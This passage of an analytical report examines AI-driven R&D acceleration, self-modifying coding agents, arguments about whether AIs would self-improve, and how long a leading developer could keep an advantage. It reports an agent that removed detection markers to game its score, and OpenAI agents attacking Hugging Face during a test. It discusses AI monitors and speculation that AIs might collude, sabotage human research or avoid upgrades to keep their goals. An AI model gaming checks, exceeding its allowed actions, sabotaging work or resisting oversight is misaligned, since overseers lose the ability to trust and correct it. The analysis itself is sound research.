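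Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

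The index may also overstate the acceleration. It measures tasks with easily checked answers, where AI may be improving fastest, and METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make recent growth look more impressive. But METR said that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

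METR's findings fit Drexler's prediction about the development process quite well. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant, and that it made few contributions entirely by itself. The improved abilities also arrived in separately trained models. Three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. So research can speed up substantially while people run it and each model stays fixed once it is finished. But a doubled pace doesn't show that the feedback could sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues try to determine whether it could.

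### Programs that rewrite their own code

Some programs do modify themselves. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of the same name. It starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and a harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive and uses records of that agent's attempts at programming problems to suggest an improvement. The agent then edits its own code, and the new version attempts a set of problems. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. This lets the system keep a change that is useless at first but leads to a better agent several rounds later.

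After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a test based on real bug reports, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents found changes that an engineer might have made, such as viewing only part of a file, or trying several solutions and picking the best.

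The researchers also ran a version in which the agent that wrote the changes never improved, and another that kept only the latest agent instead of an archive. Both did worse than the full system. These results are good evidence that self-modification contributed to the gains, at least when the task is programming, where a better programmer is also better at editing itself.

However, the agents couldn't retrain the language model, change how the system chose from the archive or alter the tests. One agent showed why it helps to keep the tests out of reach. The researchers wanted it to stop claiming to have used tools that it hadn't used. It removed the markers they used to detect false claims, and got a perfect score without solving the problem. An agent that also controlled its own evaluation could have mistaken this for progress and built on it.

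Later systems have loosened some of these limits. The agent with the highest score doesn't always have the best descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, selects agents by how well their descendants perform. It got better results than the Darwin Gödel Machine with less computation. *Hyperagents*, a 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, describes a system that can also rewrite the part of itself that decides what to change. The system added lasting memory and performance tracking to itself, and these additions also helped on different kinds of tasks. This comes closer to strong self-modification, but the language model inside the system still didn't change.

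It isn't clear where the gains would level off, since 80 rounds is a short run. Results from a related program suggest that the underlying model limits them. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), Robeyns and colleagues report that their agent raised its score from 17% to 53% on a sample of SWE-bench problems by rewriting its harness. It gained little on mathematics and science questions, where performance already depended mostly on the language model.

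Progress on SWE-bench also allows a rough comparison between improving the harness and building a new model. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 percentage points with a fixed model. Anthropic reports that leading AI systems rose from the low single digits to near the maximum score in about two years. Better harnesses explain some of that rise, but new models made much of it possible. The comparison is unfair to self-modification in one respect, because companies spent far more on new models than researchers spent on these experiments.

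OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a reason to expect new models to matter more than harness changes. It describes AI development as training a general model to predict a very large body of data, then using further training or prompts to bring out the resulting abilities. Rewriting a harness belongs to the second stage. If most of an AI system's ability comes from the first stage, an agent that can edit only its harness will soon have few large gains left to make.

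### Improving the process that trains a successor

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, contributes to that first stage. A person gives it a program and a way to score the results. Gemini models propose edits, and the system runs each edited program and records its score. It then uses the more promising programs as examples for the next proposals. AlphaEvolve can work on any problem whose answers a computer can score quickly.

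Google has used AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller ones, which made an important part of the training software 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and simplified a circuit for one of the company's AI chips.

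The feedback loop runs through several systems. Gemini proposes the faster code, and Google uses that code to train a later Gemini, which can power a better AlphaEvolve. No system has to edit itself, and engineers can check the code before deploying it. Drexler described almost exactly this arrangement, in which a bounded service improves the tools that build other services.

The direct effect on training time is small. A 90-day training run would finish about 22 hours sooner. If each round of improvement saved another 1% and took three months, halving the training time would take about 17 years, even if the savings never got harder to find. AlphaEvolve's developers called the gains moderate and said that the feedback took months. The system is better evidence of where AI can drive improvement than of how fast that improvement can become. Its other discoveries, and the time it saves engineers,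 would add to the total gain.

### General models with bounded jobs

Drexler's picture of specialised services fits current AI development less well. At Anthropic, versions of the same general model write code, review it, run experiments and evaluate the results. AlphaEvolve does a bounded job, but it too relies on general models to generate ideas. OpenAI also describes starting with one general system and specialising it afterwards.

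Drexler accepted in 2023 that one general technology might provide many services. On this reading, his remaining prediction is that laboratories would divide the work into limited jobs and have separate systems check one another. That is partly true. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and an automated monitor examined each action before the agent could carry it out. The monitor blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in a month.

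This arrangement gives less protection than Drexler's separate services were supposed to provide. If a coding agent and its reviewer share weights, they may share blind spots. In a test on past incidents, Anthropic found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. People see very little of the agents' work directly. A second monitoring system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of them to staff.

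Giving agents a specific task also doesn't guarantee that they will keep to it. OpenAI's agents had a specific test to complete when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering the attack. Drexler had warned that closely connected services could begin to act like an agent, and the attack suggests that this danger is greater when each service is itself a capable general agent.

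The current process of AI improvement consists mostly of general agents with limited jobs, and people connect many of those jobs by deciding what comes next. This differs from both a pool of narrow services and a single agent in charge of its own improvement. It is uncertain how long people will keep making these decisions, since Anthropic's agents can already delegate hours of work to other agents.

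### What would tell the predictions apart

The headline figures can't show how long this arrangement will last. Two laboratories could both report that AI leads 26% of their research. One might use thousands of agents that each complete an assigned task within a day and retain nothing afterwards. The other might use a single agent that runs for a year, remembers everything it has learned and chooses its own next project. Only the second laboratory would be approaching the classic scenario.

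Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI research has been automated and whether people can still oversee it. Several would help test Drexler's predictions, though they weren't designed for that. One is a list of the actions that AI systems are allowed to take without human approval. If an agent could change its own harness, start a large training run and replace itself with the resulting model, much more of the improvement would be happening inside the agent. Improvement would still take place in the wider process if the agent could only submit code for someone else to approve.

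Another proposal is to survey staff whenever a laboratory makes an important decision, such as setting research priorities, starting a training run or releasing a model. The survey would record how much AI contributed and how closely people supervised it. These answers would be more informative than the share of code that AI writes, because a laboratory could automate all its programming and still have people make every important decision.

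Some of the other measures would show how much work AI does but not how the laboratory organises that work. As automation increases, a company may employ fewer researchers, spend a larger share of its budget on computing and use more of that computing to run AI workers. This could happen with either narrow services or general agents. Distinguishing between them would require laboratories to also disclose how many differently trained models they use, how long each assignment lasts, and whether agents keep their own plans and memories between assignments.

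Experiments that compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together would help show whether people still add anything. If AI alone did best on tasks with an exact score but worse on open-ended ones, as the evidence so far suggests, laboratories would have a reason to keep people in charge of research priorities. If AI alone did best on both, competition might soon lead laboratories to remove people from those decisions.

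METR reported some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Even with complete automation, Drexler could still be right about where improvement takes place, since agents that never change themselves could train each successor. His prediction would fail if an agent redesigned its own learning while running and most of the progress came from those changes instead of from new models.

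## Whether an agent gains by modifying itself

At the leading laboratories, people still decide whether a new model may work on its successor. Suppose a model with its own goals could make that decision. A more capable version might achieve those goals better, but it might also have different goals, and would then work against the original ones. An agent that could easily improve itself might therefore have good reason not to, even if its owners would gain from the upgrade.

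### Why most goals seem to call for improvement

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that goal-seeking systems will tend to improve themselves and to protect their goals from change. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Better planning would help an agent whether its goal is to make paperclips or to find new drugs. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly concludes that AIs that can improve themselves probably will.

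Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent an agent from improving itself. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagines an agent that feels sick whenever it thinks about changing its source code. It could still build a second agent to run the improved code, or add a layer of software on top of its own and edit only that. The second agent would be a successor, not a modified version of the first, so the drive to improve doesn't always lead to self-modification.

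In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) agrees that many kinds of agent would value greater intelligence, but adds that this depends on their goals and situation. Intelligence takes time, effort and storage. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom thinks the case for improvement is strongest for an agent with nearly unlimited goals and a chance to become the first superintelligence. The classic argument is about such an agent, but most agents wouldn't be in that position.

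An agent also has a reason to keep its goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, describe a paperclip maker that considers switching to thumbtacks. Because it still values paperclips, it judges each option by how many paperclips will result, so it will probably keep its goal. But if people can inspect its goals and will switch it off unless it cares about them, it may make more paperclips by really starting to care. The agent keeps its goal only as a means to making paperclips, and would change it if that produced more.

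### What the mathematics takes for granted

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn part of this reasoning into a theorem. They divide the universe into regions and give the agent a utility function that adds up scores for the final state of each region. The agent's resources determine which actions it can take, and it always follows the best available plan.

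In a small version of the example, the agent wants as many 1s as possible in region A, which contains ten 0s, and doesn't care about region B, which contains ten digits of either kind. Destroying a digit releases one unit of energy, and changing a 0 to a 1 takes one unit. If the agent leaves B alone, it has to destroy half of A to change the other half, and ends up with five 1s. If it destroys everything in B, it can change all ten 0s in A. In general, suppose that taking resources from a region the agent doesn't care about uses no more than it yields, and that those resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise achieve. Then every optimal plan interferes with that region.

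This is a good argument that a powerful agent with such goals wouldn't ignore people, but we can learn much less from it about self-improvement. The agent in the model can already find the best plan, so it has no use for more intelligence. It also stands outside the world it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they can represent better thinking only crudely, for example by letting the agent act more often once it has certain resources. Extra resources in the model never do harm and can't change the agent's goals, so the model leaves out the danger that might make a real agent hesitate.

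*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) lets an agent change its goals. Suppose an agent running a paperclip factory could rewrite its goal so that doing nothing earned it a perfect score. The change is attractive if the agent cares about the score it will have afterwards, but it will refuse if it considers how many paperclips the factory would then make. The paper proves that an agent won't modify itself if it takes the effects of the change into account and judges them by its current utility function. But the proof assumes that the agent knows what each change would do to it, and a real agent might have to guess.

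### An upgrade that might change the agent's goals

Many people fear superintelligent AI because nobody knows how to make sure that it has acceptable goals. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI would face the same problem with an improved version of itself, and that this uncertainty would stop most AIs that could improve themselves from doing so.

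Copying its goals into the new version would not always help the AI. If it wants to maximise the paperclips that it makes itself, a copy with the same goal would compete with it for the same metal. An AI may also care about something slightly different from what its training rewarded. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it learned to collect all of them. Later, in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key, though half were useless.

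Suppose an AI trained to make paperclips comes to care about bending metal. It uses the same rewards to train a better version, which discovers that casting is faster and comes to care about casting. The new version makes more paperclips, but from the first AI's point of view the upgrade has failed. The first AI couldn't simply transfer its own goal to the new version, because that goal is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

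According to Salib, an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it learns to improve itself, recognise the danger to its goals, and make sure that an improved version keeps them.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve itself, recognise the danger, preserve its goals | Improves at first, then stops until it can preserve its goals |
| Improve itself, preserve its goals, recognise the danger | Improves without stopping |
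| Recognise the danger, improve itself, preserve its goals | Waits until it can preserve its goals |
| Recognise the danger, preserve its goals, improve itself | Improves once it can, with its goals intact |
| Preserve its goals, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger of self-improvement first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later learn to preserve their goals. He reasons that most people can understand the danger, only a few can improve the best AI, and nobody has worked out how to control the goals of a more capable system. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

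Salib makes an exception for systems with no awareness of their own goals, which people could use as tools to improve AI. That covers many of Drexler's services, since a program that only searches for better training methods has no goals to protect. General models are a harder case. Salib reports that GPT-4 could already explain the danger of self-improvement, yet Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, including code for developing its successors. Evidently, being able to describe the danger doesn't stop a system from doing the work. Current models may have no lasting goals to lose, or they may follow instructions anyway.

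### Why an agent might take the risk

Let *p* be the probability that an upgraded agent keeps its goals, and suppose that an upgrade with different goals would achieve nothing the agent values. The agent then expects to gain from upgrading if:

*p* > value it can achieve now / value it could achieve after a successful upgrade

If the upgrade would triple what the agent achieves, it is worth the risk whenever *p*, the chance that the upgrade preserves the agent's goals, is above one third. Suppose each of ten upgrades doubles what the agent can achieve and has a 90% chance of preserving its goals. The agent has about a 35% chance of keeping its goals through all ten and achieving 1,024 times as much, so on average it achieves about 357 times as much. An agent that cares only about the average would go ahead, even though it would probably lose its goals. But an agent that already has a 95%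 chance of completing a limited task would need *p* to be above 95%.

Salib's argument is therefore strongest for agents with modest goals, and weakest for the unlimited maximisers that people worry about most. Even such a maximiser might wait until it has worked out how to preserve its goals, since it may lose very little by waiting if it has centuries ahead of it. It risks losing much only if something might replace it in the meantime.

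Some upgrades also carry much less risk. Faster code or more processors needn't change an agent's goals. Salib accepts that better hardware is fairly safe, but replies that an AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would notice, and that a mind running very fast might develop new priorities. An AI that could rent more computers wouldn't need the factory, so renting seems the easiest way around his argument. Trying a change and undoing it if it goes wrong is less promising because, as Salib points out, a successor with different goals would want to keep them. An unchanged copy of the agent could monitor the successor, but it would have to control a system more capable than itself.

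Some agents may not care whether they keep their goals. If most agents avoid modifying themselves, these few will improve first and may soon outperform the rest. An agent's makers may also give it no choice. A commenter in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively*, an online discussion, expects companies to have their AIs improve themselves as soon as they can, and notes that this has in some ways begun.

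Salib replies that the first AIs able to improve themselves might cooperate to prevent such improvement. There would be few of them, and they might be able to read each other's code to check that none was cheating. They might also sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. Such sabotage would itself be dangerous, and it would work only if people failed to notice. A company that caught a model refusing or sabotaging the work would probably retrain it or use another one.

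### Proving that a successor can be trusted

A cautious agent might insist on a proof that its successor is safe, but it would then run into a problem in logic known as the Löbian obstacle, even if it understood its own goals perfectly.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe. It wants to install a successor that uses the same axioms but finds proofs faster. It can't check all the successor's proofs in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. That guarantee would include the statement "If these axioms prove that cutting off a hospital's power is safe, then it is safe." By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, the agent can prove that statement only if it can already prove that cutting off the power is safe. The same holds for every other action, so an agent that could prove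 the general guarantee could also prove that every action is safe, and its proofs would no longer distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones.

A successor with stronger axioms doesn't help, because it can prove everything the original can and more. The agent can trust a successor with suitably weaker axioms, but then each generation would have to reason from weaker axioms than the last. Leaving itself unchanged doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the agent would also need a reason to trust proofs it will find in the future.

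The obstacle matters less to an agent that accepts good evidence instead of proof. Engineers test software without proving that it will always work, and the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its new versions in the same way. But small risks add up over many generations. If each successor has a 99% chance of being trustworthy, the chance that a hundred in a row are trustworthy is about 37%.

*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) raises a more basic difficulty. We can say that an agent has changed but kept its goals only if something stays fixed for comparison. For example, the agent might check each new version against a written list of its goals. If an upgrade also rewrites the list or the program that does the checking, passing the check no longer shows that the agent has kept its original goals. The agent can avoid this by protecting the list and the program, but then it can't change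 every part of itself. The argument therefore applies mainly to agents that can rewrite everything, which Drexler thinks nobody needs.

### Improvements that damage learning

An agent could keep its goals and still harm itself by losing the ability to learn reliably. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that accept any change they can prove will immediately increase their utility. The researchers call the conflict between these immediate gains and reliable learning the utility-learning tension.

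Suppose an agent has to learn a rule that sorts points on a line into two groups. It starts with simple rules and allows itself more complicated ones whenever they fit its data better. With ten examples, rules based on polynomials of degree nine can fit any labels, even random ones. Each change improves the agent's score on those examples, but once it allows these rules, a perfect score is no evidence that it will sort the next point correctly.

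The measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree *d* on a line, it is *d* + 1. The theorem concerns the combined family of all the rules that the agent could ever reach by modifying itself under its utility function *u*, which Wang and colleagues write as G_reach(*u*). This family is learnable if and only if there is a finite number *K* such that:

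VC(G_reach(*u*)) ≤ *K*

A family of rules is "learnable" here if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough to get that close to the best rule in the family, whatever distribution the examples come from. The theorem assumes that the agent draws its examples independently from one fixed distribution and that each answer is simply right or wrong. The limit has to hold for all the reachable versions of the agent taken together, so limiting each version separately isn't enough.

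Wang and colleagues also propose a safeguard. The agent may accept a change only if the new version stays within a family of limited flexibility, chosen in advance, and does clearly better on separate test data. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the agent's true error rate by at least a fixed margin. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30%, the best version in the family has a rate of 10%, and the margin is 2 points, the agent can make at most ten changes. But the agent might score higher if it weakened the safeguard, so the safeguard needs protection too. A laboratory can protect it by keeping the tests out of the agent's reach.

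The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, but large neural networks often learn well even when worst-case analysis would predict failure, so an agent that broke the condition might be fine in practice. The proof that an agent would keep making itself more flexible without limit also assumes that its utility function rewards flexibility directly. Still, an agent has reason to be careful with changes that only raise its current score. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that people should be careful too, because the agent also has to learn from their corrections.

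### Tasks that end

The agents discussed so far have lasting goals to protect, but in *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that highly capable systems needn't have any. He starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If so, a superintelligent system could have the goal of translating one book by this evening on the computers it has been given. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from a goal that extends some way into the future, which the translator lacks. Once it has delivered the translation, it has no reason to survive or to keep its goals.

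An agent may not have time to improve itself. Suppose an upgrade takes three hours and doubles the agent's speed. With four hours of work left, the agent would take five hours if it upgraded first, so it should start the work immediately. The upgrade saves time only if more than six hours of work remain. A more intelligent agent faces the same comparison, though it might find a quicker upgrade.

A task can sound limited when it isn't. Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on acquiring resources to keep rechecking the count. Drexler's argument therefore requires limits on time and resources as well as on the result. Even then, a system might break the rules within its deadline, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. Short tasks remove most of the reason for long-term self-improvement, but can still leave an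 agent some reason to seize something useful.

Drexler is right that intelligence alone doesn't give a system lasting aims. But an agent that has to run a company for ten years would have plenty of time to benefit from upgrading itself, and a reason to care what its goals will be next year.

### Renting ability instead

Even an agent with lasting goals may not need to change itself if it can call on other systems. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. An agent that needs better chemistry, for example, can use a chemistry service without changing its own goals or decision-making. Services could therefore make self-modification less valuable to the agent, as Drexler says they do for its owners.

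Bostrom's remark seems to imply that the agent would depend on suppliers who might refuse to help it, though he doesn't say this. Suppose an agent achieves a value of 1 by itself, 2.8 by using services, and 3 by upgrading itself and keeping its goals. If the upgrade has a 90% chance of preserving its goals and is worth nothing if it fails to, it is worth 2.7 on average, so using services is slightly better. If there is also a 20% chance that suppliers will cut the agent off, using services is worth only 2.44 on average (0.8 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 1), and upgrading is better.

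The agent also has to know that the advice is reliable. If a service is much more capable than the agent, the agent may be unable to tell good advice from manipulation, just as it may be unable to verify a successor's goals. But it can compare several services and stop using one that misleads it, whereas it may be unable to reverse a change to its own goals.

An agent can usually rent what it needs if its suppliers would accept its aims, but it has much more reason to build up its own abilities, or take theirs, if they would refuse to help. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades only as long as it gains more from trade than it could gain by force.

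## Whether one agent or developer could keep a lead

Whether an agent gains more by force than by trade depends on how strong its rivals are. If they are nearly as capable, even a very capable agent has to bargain with them, and so does the company that runs it. A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for world domination, therefore requires an agent or developer to get far ahead and stay there long enough to use the lead.

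### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this question on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and live in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-foom debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange ("foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff). They agreed that machine intelligence deserved a lot of attention. One of their main disagreements was about whether a single AI would drive an intelligence explosion or whether the explosion would be spread across the economy.

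Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that plans to develop a set of tools that improve each other, keep them secret, and use them only to make better tools until it can take over the world. He asked whether an investor should believe in the plan. He compared UberTool to Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which demonstrated the computer mouse and linked documents in 1968. Engelbart hoped that such inventions would make his team better at inventing. Many of the ideas succeeded, but mostly through other people's work, and his team never gained a large lead over the rest of the industry.

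Hanson expected AI to follow the same pattern. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares this pattern to the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Many people contributed over a long time, building on one another's inventions. If progress consists of many small innovations that spread, no project can get far ahead by finding a few of them first.

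Secrecy can also slow a project down. Suppose ten equally productive projects share all their discoveries, then one stops sharing and the other nine exclude it. It now gets only its own new discoveries, a tenth of what it got before, so it has to make discoveries ten times as fast to keep advancing at its old pace.

Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI could speed up by that much and more, while its rivals still depended on human researchers. He also doubted that AIs with different designs could easily exchange knowledge or components. A project with such an AI would lose little by working alone.

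Hanson has so far been more accurate about sharing, since leading laboratories build similar models and one group's methods often work for another. Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning advanced much faster and earlier than he had argued in the debate. But he was most confident in his claims about AI well above the level of John von Neumann, so gradual, shared progress below that level is only weak evidence against him.

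### Whether slightly weaker systems come first

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that AI could make growth extremely fast. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he argues that the disagreement over fast takeoff is mostly about what happens before anyone builds a powerful general AI. He expects weaker systems to have radically transformed the world by then. If he is right, an agent that could overpower today's institutions would face companies and armies already using AI almost as capable.

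He turns this into a testable prediction. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. "Slow" is misleading here, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Bostrom used "slow takeoff" for one that lasts decades or centuries.

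World output hasn't yet doubled at any of these speeds, so the prediction is untested. Output may also be a poor measure of who has power. An AI could take control of important computer systems before it had much effect on GDP, particularly if companies were slow to adopt it or regulations kept it out of large industries. Christiano's prediction could then fail because AI took over too early rather than because it improved too suddenly.

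Even if Christiano is right that progress will be smooth, the leader could be far ahead. Smooth progress means that each system comes slightly after a slightly weaker one. But if progress is fast enough, a rival only a few months behind may have a much weaker system.

### What a lead in months is worth

A lead in time translates into a lead in ability as follows:

leader's ability / follower's ability = 2^(lag / doubling time)

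If ability doubles every four months, a leader is twice as capable as a follower four months behind. If AI research makes progress ten times as fast, ability doubles about every 12 days, or ten times in four months. A leader is then 1,024 times as capable as a follower who is still four months behind.

For example, "ability" could mean the length of the tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. If the follower's AI can do one-hour tasks, the AI of a leader ahead by a factor of 2 can do two-hour tasks. If the leader is ahead by a factor of 1,024, its AI can do tasks that would take a person about six months of full-time work.

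The result depends mostly on what the follower does. In the next table, the leader starts twice as capable as the follower and then speeds up tenfold.

| What the follower does | Leader's advantage after 4 months | Leader's advantage after 8 months | Lag after 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at its old pace | 1,024× | 524,288× | 7.6 months |
| Stays four months behind | 1,024× | 1,024× | 4 months |
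| Speeds up tenfold one month later | 9.5× | 9.5× | 1.3 months |
| Copies each advance after one month | 5.7× | 5.7× | 1 month |
| Speeds up tenfold at the same time | 2× | 2× | 12 days |

A follower can stay four months behind only if it also speeds up, because it has to make each advance four months after the leader did. If it can't speed up, the gap grows without limit for as long as the leader keeps its pace. If it speeds up at the same time as the leader, the leader is never more than twice as capable, and the lag shrinks to 12 days.

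A temporary burst of progress can also create a lasting lead. Suppose the leader speeds up tenfold for four months and then runs out of improvements. A follower that had continued at its old pace would be ten doublings behind and need another 40 months to catch up. The leader could therefore keep a large advantage for years even if the conditions for sustained acceleration didn't hold.

Nobody has measured a tenfold acceleration. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. At twice the earlier pace, a four-month lag in this example would amount to two doublings, or a factor of 4.

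### How long leads last now

Leads among AI models have been short. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and about June 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. These figures are for models, so a company that replaced its own leading model could have stayed in front for longer than seven weeks.

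These figures are about the leading models, and other developers may have to wait longer for similar abilities. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a good way to measure how quickly abilities spread beyond the companies that first develop them. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. An earlier estimate put the gap at three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

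Four months is probably an underestimate of the lag. For each day, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when no leading model was significantly better. This counts an open model as caught up even if its score is a little lower, as long as the difference could be noise. When they required its score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

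There are two other reasons to think so. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. The index also leaves out models that companies have not released.

The gap between open and closed models in computer security matters more for questions of power. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

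On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier. AISI also asked models to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as a model released nearly seven months earlier. The simulated network had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than a real, well-protected company.

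Other tests suggest a similar or larger gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months in October 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Followers also tend to pay less for the same ability. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with the older closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. A few months after the leader gains an ability, many more people can afford to use it.

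### Why past lags may not last

The record covers a period in which people did most AI research and companies usually sold their best models soon after training them. Rivals could test those models, learn from their strengths, and sometimes train on their outputs. If a company instead kept its best model for its own research, its rivals would have less to copy just as the company's research sped up. AISI also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

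Differences in computing power could also matter more if AI systems do the research. When people do it, a laboratory with twice as many chips can run more experiments but still needs staff to design them. AI researchers run on chips, so extra chips can also provide more researchers. A follower that stole the leader's model but had fewer chips would have equally good researchers but fewer of them.

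Automation can help followers too. An open-weight model that can do AI research gives every laboratory some of the speed-up the leader had a few months before. Followers can also avoid ideas that they hear the leader has tried without success. It is therefore unclear whether the lag would grow or shrink, but the arithmetic shows that even a constant lag would produce a much larger gap.

Rivals might find it harder to keep up with a self-modifying agent than with a laboratory. When a laboratory trains a successor, the improvement usually comes from methods that its staff could take to another company. An agent that redesigned itself might be the only one to understand its methods. But the agent would still run on computers that somebody owns, and anyone who copied its files would get all its improvements at once. To keep its lead, the agent would have to prevent its owners, their employees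 and foreign spies from copying it.

### What exists, what is for sale and what defenders use

Drexler's case against a runaway agent depends on AI capabilities being widely available. But a laboratory may develop a capability before offering it for sale, and the capability may be on sale long before it protects anyone.

OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra is an example of a partial release. In September 2026, OpenAI gave some organisations a version that was for defensive security work only and lacked some of the model's abilities. It planned to open up the more advanced functions gradually through Daybreak, its programme for defenders, according to ITmedia NEWS's Japanese article *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026).

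Google also briefly restricted access to its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. Kanchwala (2026), in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reported on 1 October that trusted security teams would get it first. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, says these consumers were subscribers to Google's paid AI plans.

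In November, OpenAI introduced a more specialised system, GPT-6 Cyber, which is a version of Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding exploitable weaknesses and developing fixes. At first, only selected customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised attack testing, could use it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that OpenAI planned to admit all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks. OpenAI would still decide who could use it after that.

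The restrictions cover abilities that seem valuable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model also helped develop working attacks on 948 weaknesses in Linux, and solved 48.5% of the tasks in a test of attack skills, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor. These are mostly OpenAI's own results, and outsiders have verified few of them so far, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, confirmed that the model had found serious flaws and helped fix them.

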